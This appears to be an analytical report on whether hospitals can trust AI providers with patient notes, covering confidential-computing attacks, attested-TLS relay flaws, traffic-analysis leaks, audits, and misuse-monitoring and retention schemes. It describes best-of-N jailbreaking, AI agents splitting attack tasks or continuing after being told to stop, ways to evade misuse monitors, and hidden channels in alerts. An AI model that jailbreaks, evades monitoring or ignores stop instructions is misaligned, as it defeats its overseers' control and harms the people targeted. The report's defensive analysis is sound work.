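The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who cannot decrypt it can still see when a value recurs and may be able to work out what it is. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers, which had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte for the server version. Even a language model with only 8 billion parameters, at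 two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, far more than the earlier version could protect.

The TEE.fail team extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it was fully patched and trusted. With that key, the team could sign a statement that any computer was a genuine TDX machine. A hospital's software would receive a valid signature, a fresh nonce and an approved measurement, and would send its notes to a computer with no protection.

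The researchers could also pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and ran a language model application outside any protected environment. A GPU's attestation shows that a real GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The customer relies on the processor's attestation to know that this GPU will handle the prompt, so a forged processor attestation makes both unreliable.

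On AMD's processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. This result is narrower because the team did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, but the attack still exposed secrets the hardware was supposed to hide.

### The host has physical access

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside what their products protect against. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to register a vulnerability. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. The security company Kaspersky takes a similar view of WireTap in *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, arguing that it made a known weakness far cheaper to exploit.

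The manufacturers are right about what they promised, but their position doesn't account for the host, which is the party a hospital most wants to exclude. The host is the model provider or the cloud company it rents from, and it owns the servers and employs the people who open them. If the hospital has to trust the host not to fit an interposer, it is again relying on a company's promise, though a narrower one.

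How much this matters depends on who might break the promise. Attestation remains good protection against carelessness, because an interposer has to be fitted deliberately. It should also stop a rogue administrator who can log in to the host machine but cannot touch the hardware, as long as the firmware is sound. *Staleus* (2026) describes a firmware flaw that let a malicious hypervisor read and write the memory of a fully attested AMD virtual machine without an interposer. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, which is another reason to refuse machines running old firmware.

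A determined host is harder to stop. It could use a key from one machine to make any number of unprotected computers pass attestation. A court or government might also try to force a host to use such an attack, although that order would be much more drastic than one to preserve existing logs. Attestation still makes deception harder, since the host would have to modify hardware secretly and rely on the staff involved to keep quiet.

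Several countermeasures make a stolen key less useful. A customer's software can accept only machines on a list of those known to be in secure buildings, or require proof of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have begun to do this, and Apple's hardware ledger for its servers at Google has a similar purpose. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to. These measures would stop an outsider who extracts a key from a server at home. They all depend on the organisation holding the approved machines being trustworthy, so they don't help when that organisation is under suspicion.

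Changes to the hardware could protect against the host too, but they will take longer. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that the mode stops someone who only watches memory, as in TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in current processors. Intel will also drop SGX after its next Xeon generation in favour of TDX, which TEE.fail also broke. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel did not give security as the reason for the change.

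### A flaw in attested connections

Researchers have also found a weakness in how customers connect to attested machines. In ordinary TLS, a certificate proves which company the server belongs to. Some confidential services use attested TLS, which replaces the certificate with an attestation, so the customer learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker could divert an attested TLS connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE anywhere could therefore endanger every such connection. This makes the physical attacks more serious, because guards at the provider's data centre cannot protect a machine elsewhere. The attacker would still have to redirect the hospital's network traffic.

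In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported the diversion attack and a relay attack. In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the hospital and a genuine machine and forwards the machine's attestation to the hospital. The hospital accepts the attestation but shares its encryption key with the attacker.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed this with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. A secure protocol would satisfy the condition

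for all *ev*, *x* and *y*: if Client(*ev*, *x*) and Server(*ev*, *y*), then *x* = *y*.

Here *ev* is the attestation, *x* is the client's secret after it accepts the attestation, and *y* is the attested server's secret. In a relay, both ends hold the same *ev*, but *x* and *y* differ because each end set up its secret with the attacker. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, including a nonce from the client and the server's public key. None met the condition for the key that encrypts the customer's data.

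All seven designs attest the machine during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on keys, before the client has authenticated the server. The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when the final key exists and the attestation can refer to it.

An attack is easier if the attestation contains only the client's nonce, because the attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine. If the attestation also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which a bug in the server's software might expose. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is a fair description of the relay attack, so developers can fix the problem without waiting for new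 chips.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Privasys had moved to attestation after the handshake by September 2026. In August, another developer, Cocos AI, had published two further flaws with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The paper's September draft lists two implementations as still vulnerable: Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's.

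The draft also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the relay flaw has a severity score of 7.5 while the published hardware flaws score 5.9 or less. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out WireTap and TEE.fail, which have no score since the manufacturers consider them out of scope.

Meta's Private Processing has an extra layer that makes an attack by outsiders harder. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review that Meta commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. They had already observed that attested TLS does not prove who owns the machine, but they pointed out that WhatsApp also encrypts each request with the key of a gateway that Meta runs, so a successful connection must at least have passed through Meta's systems. This layer does little against an attacker inside Meta,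 whom the TEE is also meant to exclude.

### What encryption does not hide

Even if the hardware and protocol were sound, anyone watching the network could see the size and timing of encrypted packets. Chat services usually stream an answer as the model generates it, so these packets reveal something about the text's length and rhythm. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested whether an observer could use this pattern to identify a prompt's topic without decrypting anything.

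The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent these and 11,716 unrelated questions to 28 language models and trained classifiers on the resulting traffic. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

A real observer would have to find a few relevant conversations among many others, so the researchers also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, the classifier still found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations, and every conversation it flagged was on that topic. If each conversation had an independent chance of detection in that range, someone who raised the topic in ten conversations would have a 40% to 89% chance of being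 detected at least once.

Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900 at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, more than the number of correct ones. The experiment is good evidence that topics leak, but weaker evidence that an observer could confidently accuse a particular person.

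After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure added random text of varying length to their streamed responses. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI introduced a countermeasure. The study tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and adding dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none prevented it completely. A simpler option for a hospital that summarises notes overnight is to switch streaming off and receive each summary in one piece. An observer would then see little beyond the total length and the delay.

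Confidential services also leak information through traffic analysis. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta did not pad the messages on its attested connections, and noted that a malicious member of a WhatsApp group could try to trigger summaries of a recognisable length. They considered some of this risk unavoidable in any practical system.

### What the hired reviewers found

Meta and Google each hired security firms to examine their systems and let the firms publish the results. The reviewers had much more access than an outside researcher has and examined the software in more detail than a SOC 2 auditor usually would.

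| | NCC Group on Meta | Trail of Bits on Meta | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | First half of 2025 | Before launch | April to September 2025 |
| Effort | 115 person-days | Not stated | 100 person-days |
| Findings | 21, the most notable three rated medium | 28, eight of them high severity | A timing leak and flaws in attestation |
| Result | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 left open | Google was working on fixes |

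Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed Meta's system, mainly by reading source code, and confirmed that it kept no user data after processing a request. This is among the best evidence for non-retention at any large AI service, because the reviewers could examine the logging code and the storage settings together. They also found two ways the system could have failed to protect user data. The host could have given the protected virtual machine extra network connections and used them to take data out, and an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known flaws indefinitely. Meta fixed both.

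Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes faults that would have let a Meta insider read messages while attestation still passed. The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so an insider could have used them to add code that copied every message. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware, which a malicious hypervisor could have used to reach protected memory. WhatsApp also accepted the patch level that firmware reported for itself, and old firmware could report a false one. Meta fixed these problems before launch and left eight issues open, all of low or informational severity.

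Trail of Bits found that an attacker who compromised a TEE once could reuse its attestation forever, so Meta added a nonce from each client's connection. This prevents reuse, but a nonce alone is one of the seven designs that Sardar and colleagues found open to relay attacks. Trail of Bits had recommended a stronger link to the connection, using a proposed standard for attesting after the handshake. Meta has since updated its specification to include the server's public key, but that design is still described as vulnerable in the September draft. Bakos Lang and colleagues had separately found that Meta stored the matching private key unencrypted inside the protected virtual machine. They rated this a low risk, and Meta accepted the risk, but the relay research gives Meta a stronger reason to guard that key.

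NCC's assessment of physical attacks is also out of date. In August 2025 the firm considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as Meta checked each device's identity, but the TEE.fail attack was published two months later. The device check still guards against machines that Meta does not own, and Trail of Bits also had Meta restrict which processors the system would trust, but neither measure constrains Meta itself.

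The reviews left out several things the promises depend on. NCC did not examine the services of AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare or Fastly, the company that relays users' requests. It did not study supply-chain attacks in depth, and it warned that the code could change before launch. It found that Meta's "transparency" system did not appear to use an append-only log. Cloudflare signed and published the approved versions, so users had to trust it not to secretly approve a special version for Meta. Cloudflare and Fastly owe users nothing under their contracts with Meta. Outsiders had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to the model that checks summaries or to the instructions given to both models.

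Ten NCC Group consultants reviewed Google's Private AI Compute (NCC Group, 2025). They spent 15 of their 100 days on the public report and 64 on selected components, including the encryption between servers, the relay that hides users' network addresses, and the rules on which other services the system may contact. OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* reports that a timing leak in the relay could in theory identify users, although traffic from many people at once makes this difficult. Flaws in attestation could have allowed attackers to disrupt the service or interfere with the protocol.

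NCC concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of user data being exposed, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. A hospital can take this as good evidence that carelessness or a lone rogue employee is unlikely to expose its data, but the conclusion explicitly excludes a deceptive provider.

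## Monitoring for misuse when the provider is asked to keep nothing

Some customers might use a model to break into computer networks or to work on a biological weapon. A provider that stores no prompts can look for such misuse only while it handles each request. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that limit for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) until June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models.

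### Why detection needs a memory

Classifiers can check each request as it arrives, but some misuse is hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

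An attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking pieces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's Houze similarly said that requests can each look like ordinary research until someone reads them together.

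Sometimes the customer is the victim of misuse, as when a thief steals a hospital's API key. Each of the thief's requests may look normal, and only a comparison with the hospital's usual traffic would expose them. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by carrying on after someone has told it to stop, may also be noticeable only across many steps.

Weak evidence adds up quickly if a monitor can combine it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an honest security tester to send each request in a series. The provider learns almost nothing from one such request. If the requests are independent, the ratio for *n* of them is 1.2ⁿ, or about 9,100 for 50 requests. Even if only one customer in 10,000 were an attacker, the chance that the customer who sent all 50 was one would be nearly half.

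A monitor could do this calculation without keeping any prompts, because it needs only a running score for each account. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR. But a score reflects only what the classifier was set to detect at the time. A provider that later learns of a new kind of attack cannot search old scores for it, and a person who sees only a score cannot tell whether the alarm was false. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that both companies rely on derived signals and disagree mainly about how much of the original text someone must also keep, and who should keep it.

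### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and designated both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more protections against misuse in hacking and biology and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. Anthropic requires that prompts and outputs for Covered Models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch retention on or stay with older models under their existing terms. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats.

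Under Anthropic's stated safeguards, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive access logs. Anthropic also promised not to train on the data. These are good controls against a rogue employee, but they are weaker evidence about Anthropic as a company because it runs both the access path and the log.

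Anthropic can keep text longer than 30 days if its systems flag it or the law requires it. Its general policy allows up to two years for flagged content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, followed by automatic deletion. Until the text is deleted, a preservation order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 could apply to a hospital's notes.

The hospital can limit the exposure by dividing its work between workspaces, which are subdivisions of a customer's account that each have their own retention setting. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a workspace with retention off gets an error if it calls a Covered Model, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised ZDR for that organisation. The hospital could therefore use Fable 5 for ordinary code in one workspace and an older model under ZDR for notes in another.

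Many customers objected, especially those who used Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock had kept customers' prompts inside AWS, away from the companies that made the models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 customers had to choose a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and human review. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed Bedrock's main value, its neutrality between customers and model makers. A hospital with a health data agreement with AWS might also have needed one with Anthropic.

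Farris also criticised the launch. AWS enabled the new setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams, and recorded changes to the setting under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity. A hospital's existing alarms might therefore not go off if an employee switched it on.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike its data retention policy, and that it might lose business to competitors without such a policy.

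Anthropic makes a strong case for storing text but a less clear one for keeping it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why it should be a month. If a monitor detects misuse only after 50 related requests within 30 days, an attacker with one account could send 49 a month and stay below the threshold, but would need more than six months to try 300 variations of a jailbreak. A longer window would slow the attacker further but also expose more notes.

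Three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic withdrew both models to comply with an American export control directive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that they were available again from 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 without a similar retention requirement.

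### One platform with several rules

Retention on Bedrock now depends on which model the hospital calls. Customers choose a retention mode for an account or project. According to AWS's *Data retention*, "none" means that AWS stores nothing, "default" applies the model's own policy, and "aws_review" lets AWS keep prompts and have its staff read them. Bedrock refuses the request if the customer's mode is stricter than the model allows.

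Claude Opus 5 runs on Bedrock with zero data retention by default, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5 sharpens coding and cybersecurity work on AWS* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the rules for OpenAI's models and exempts the open-weight ones.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse monitoring | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, whatever mode the customer sets | None |
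| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing by default | None by default |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Automated, with possible review by AWS staff |
| OpenAI's proprietary models | Traffic that classifiers flag, up to 30 days | Automated |

As an exception, AWS may store and review images it flags as possible child abuse material. Eligible customers can also ask for full zero data retention on the OpenAI models.

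AWS describes human review of Fable traffic in two ways. Its abuse detection rules allow review only of traffic that a classifier has flagged, while its retention guide allows staff to review any request. The hospital should get the narrower version in writing.

AWS no longer sends Fable prompts to Anthropic. It calls the June setting, "provider_data_share", a legacy mode and says it does not share content with model providers "today". Customers who chose that mode in June can keep it and still use Fable. If AWS resumed sharing, those customers would already have given permission, so a careful hospital should change to "aws_review".

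Programmers can easily misread another setting, store=false. Including it in a request stops the customer from retrieving the response later, but for some models AWS may still keep the text for safety review. Only the mode "none" guarantees zero retention, and the hospital has to set it separately in every AWS region it uses.

### OpenAI's alternative

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, OpenAI's staff would receive an alert giving the type and severity of the activity, but not the prompts or answers. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ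 с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

OpenAI presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR for frontier models, but its current data controls let it make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. The terms do not specify how much notice it must give. Because the notices are private, other customers cannot tell how often OpenAI does this.

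There are now three arrangements with similar names:

- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The customer sets up its own storage, and OpenAI monitors for misuse automatically. The usual limits on which endpoints ZDR covers still apply.
- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing**, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Staff do not review it unless the law requires them to.
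- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may store content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

Private Retention could easily mislead a hospital, because its name includes PSP although OpenAI holds the data. The data controls describe the logs as encrypted but do not specify who has the keys. This matters because OpenAI's August promise depended on the customer having them. OpenAI refers customers to Appendix A of its PSP white paper for more about the arrangement, and the hospital should settle who will have the keys before it accepts.

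According to OpenAI's description of the Decisions API, a newer endpoint, the company may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review under Private Retention. It applies the same policy to the Responses API. If the sample were 1%, a hospital sending 1,000 notes a day would have about ten stored daily, even if none looked suspicious.

Private Retention and Safety Retention cover only three of the 28 endpoints OpenAI lists, while ordinary ZDR covers 13. Neither Private Retention nor Safety Retention covers the embeddings endpoint, which a hospital might use to index its notes. OpenAI does allow customers with a health data agreement to send patient information under either arrangement, even though it may store that information.

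### Anthropic moves storage to the customer

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers helped design it, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Large banks can already staff a security team around the clock, so their approval is limited evidence that EFS will suit a small clinic.

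EFS keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the text in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. A public beta opened on 23 November for eligible customers who use Anthropic's platform, Bedrock or Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud companies for storage.

When the monitoring software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says the case contains harm categories, its status and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

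The hospital may find it hard to investigate an alert. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the safety records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. The security team presumably has to use the identifiers to find the conversations in the hospital's own systems. If the hospital has deleted its copies, its staff might receive an alert about a note they cannot read.

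EFS also has gaps like those in ordinary ZDR. On Anthropic's platform, it covers requests through the Messages API but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital that set up its own storage but forgot to choose fully automated review could still leave its data open to human review.

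Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. It designated Fable 5.2 as a Covered Model on 9 November and extended the offer to that model. The offer covers only a customer's own internal applications, so a firm that sells summarising software to hospitals needs separate terms to pass ZDR on to them. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026.

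This interim offer weakens Anthropic's argument that safe use of these models requires retention, because for about four months some of its largest customers could use them without any text being stored. Anthropic can reply that it chose these customers and that they are unlikely to be attackers. But attackers can steal credentials even from a well-run bank, and Anthropic had cited that risk as a reason for retention.

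The table compares Anthropic's standard rule with the two designs that leave storage to the customer.

| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, with customer keys as an option for some | The customer | The customer |
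| What software reads | Retained prompts and outputs | A rolling window of stored traffic | Related requests and answers |
| What the model's maker learns | Flagged text, where it runs the review | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved reviewers, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| How a customer can contest it | No separate process described | The customer reports its findings | The customer may share evidence with OpenAI |

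Moving the text also changes who might have to produce it in court. A litigant could still demand the records from the hospital. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could also obtain them. American courts can require a company to produce documents it controls even when another organisation stores them, so the answer may depend on how much access to the records the monitoring software gives the provider.

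### Where the software reads the text

Wherever the records are stored, monitoring software has to decrypt them to look for patterns, and while it does, the text is readable in some computer's memory. The company's software may therefore be able to read text that the company promises no employee can see.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, tells Metz that Anthropic writes the software and the cloud company runs it in occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and in the version Google manages, the whole data flow stays inside the cloud company's environment. Anthropic would then need the cloud company's help to read a hospital's notes, which is a real improvement on the June design.

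The hospital can withdraw its encryption key, but the key doesn't protect the notes from a program that has permission to use it. The hospital's audit log should at least show when the program used the key, so decryption outside the expected scans would be a reason to investigate.

Attestation could let the hospital check which program does the scanning before it releases the key. Anthropic's September announcement and OpenAI's August preview don't mention attestation. The PSP white paper and setup guide may describe a signed measurement that the hospital could verify itself.

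OpenAI is working on hardware protection for the model itself. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an early test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them. Only a few customers have access. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design or a launch date. If OpenAI combines Private Inference with PSP, the safety software will probably have to run inside the protected environment too, because nothing outside could read the prompts. A public log of approved versions could then cover both the model server and the safety software.

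### What an alert can reveal

An alert that contains only a category and a severity cannot carry much text. With 20 categories and four levels of severity, it has 80 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits. A note of 3,000 characters, compressed to about one bit per character, would need around 475 alerts. OpenAI's customers receive the full alerts, so they would notice that many.

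Identifiers can hold more hidden text. If Anthropic's copy of an alert included a 128-bit conversation identifier that the monitoring software could set to any value, 24 alerts could carry the same note. Anthropic could prevent this by assigning each identifier before the software reads the conversation. There is no evidence that either company hides text in its alerts, but a customer that wants to rule it out has to know which fields leave its account and how the software fills them in.

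Alerts can also reveal sensitive information even when they work as intended. If a drug company's account triggers a warning about biological risk, the provider learns something about the company's research, and the date of the warning may show when a project began.

The provider also decides what the software looks for. A program that searches for malware today could be updated to search for mentions of a particular merger, and a single yes-or-no answer could be worth a lot of money. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, in early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed the specific criteria it used to judge activity unsafe. They have a good reason to keep some of the criteria secret, since a full list would show attackers what to avoid. An outside reviewer could examine the criteria in confidence, but as of early September neither company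 had published an independent audit of its design.

### When the customer is the attacker

A dishonest customer who controls the storage could more easily destroy evidence by deleting the records, replacing them with harmless ones or withdrawing the key before the next scan. The protected format that Exame describes should make incriminating conversations harder to find and edit, but it would not stop the storage account's owner from deleting all the records.

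A provider could detect this by keeping a hash of every record. If a record was missing or its hash no longer matched, the provider would know that someone had interfered. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 30,000 notes would take up less than a megabyte. The software would have to add random data to each record before hashing it, so that nobody could use the hash to confirm a guess at a patient's note. OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement do not describe such a check or explain what happens if a scan finds the storage empty.

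Sending alerts to the customer creates another difficulty, because these designs work best when the customer is honest and someone else is misusing its account. A bank whose credentials have been stolen will want to investigate, as will a hospital whose AI agent has started probing other computers. But a criminal with a convincing company would learn from the alert that its attack had been noticed, and could report that its own review had found nothing wrong. Eligibility checks should exclude many such companies.

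When its monitor flags an account, the provider can suspend the account but cannot read the text to check whether the alert is false. Suppose 10 of 100,000 accounts are malicious, and the monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 honest customers, so only around 8% of its alerts would be correct. One of those customers might be a hospital whose microbiologists had asked ordinary questions about anthrax. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing relevant information, so the hospital might have to show OpenAI the text it had used zero data retention (ZDR) to protect.

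## What assurance sensitive users of frontier models would need

An outside auditor could check a provider's monitoring software and storage without the hospital having to show the provider its notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors would test a company's safety and security claims against information outsiders cannot normally see, such as internal records, training data and interviews with staff.

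### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
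| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff across the company | Problems in places nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
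| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested early. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

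Customer data comes under information security, one of the four kinds of risk that the audits would cover. The examples of this risk include theft of customer data by outsiders or employees, but not a company keeping or training on data after promising not to. An auditor could still examine such promises, since the audits are meant to verify companies' security claims, but someone would have to include them in the audit's scope.

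An AAL-1 audit would add little for the hospital, because the auditor largely accepts the company's own statements. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the retention policy with samples of the logs, and would have a fair chance of catching a carelessly configured debugging tool if the samples included its logs. AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor could insist on opening any data store, and only AAL-4 aims to rule out deception by the company. No level would protect a note from a court order, because an honest company would obey the order.

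Few hospitals could pay $1 million for an audit, but 200 hospitals could split the cost at $5,000 each. They could then choose the auditor themselves, which would remove the conflict of interest in an ordinary SOC 2 audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly require that, from AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

The proposal covers only companies that develop frontier models or significantly extend them. If a small firm built summarising software on someone else's model and sold it to hospitals, the proposal would not cover the firm or its database of notes.

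### What assessors inside the companies may see

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff can otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

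Keeping customer data from METR limits how many people can read the hospital's data. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But without access to customer data, METR cannot open an abuse monitoring log to check whether it contains notes that Anthropic should have deleted.

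METR could avoid this problem by using invented data. It could open an account with ZDR, send made-up discharge notes containing random strings, and watch an Anthropic engineer search the logs, crash dumps and backups for those strings. METR would see only matches with its own text. This would be far better evidence than any customer has today, but METR does not seem to be planning such a test. The reviews it had published by early November 2026 concern misaligned models, automated research and the monitoring of AI agents, and none of their titles mentions customer data.

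OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, but none of the first assessments covers data retention or the exclusion of user data from training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company's description of their scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

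Assessors' access is more promising, since it can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor who could search the training data for a hospital's canaries would not need hundreds of pairs of random strings and a statistical test. But Apollo currently receives only the training data relevant to its own questions.

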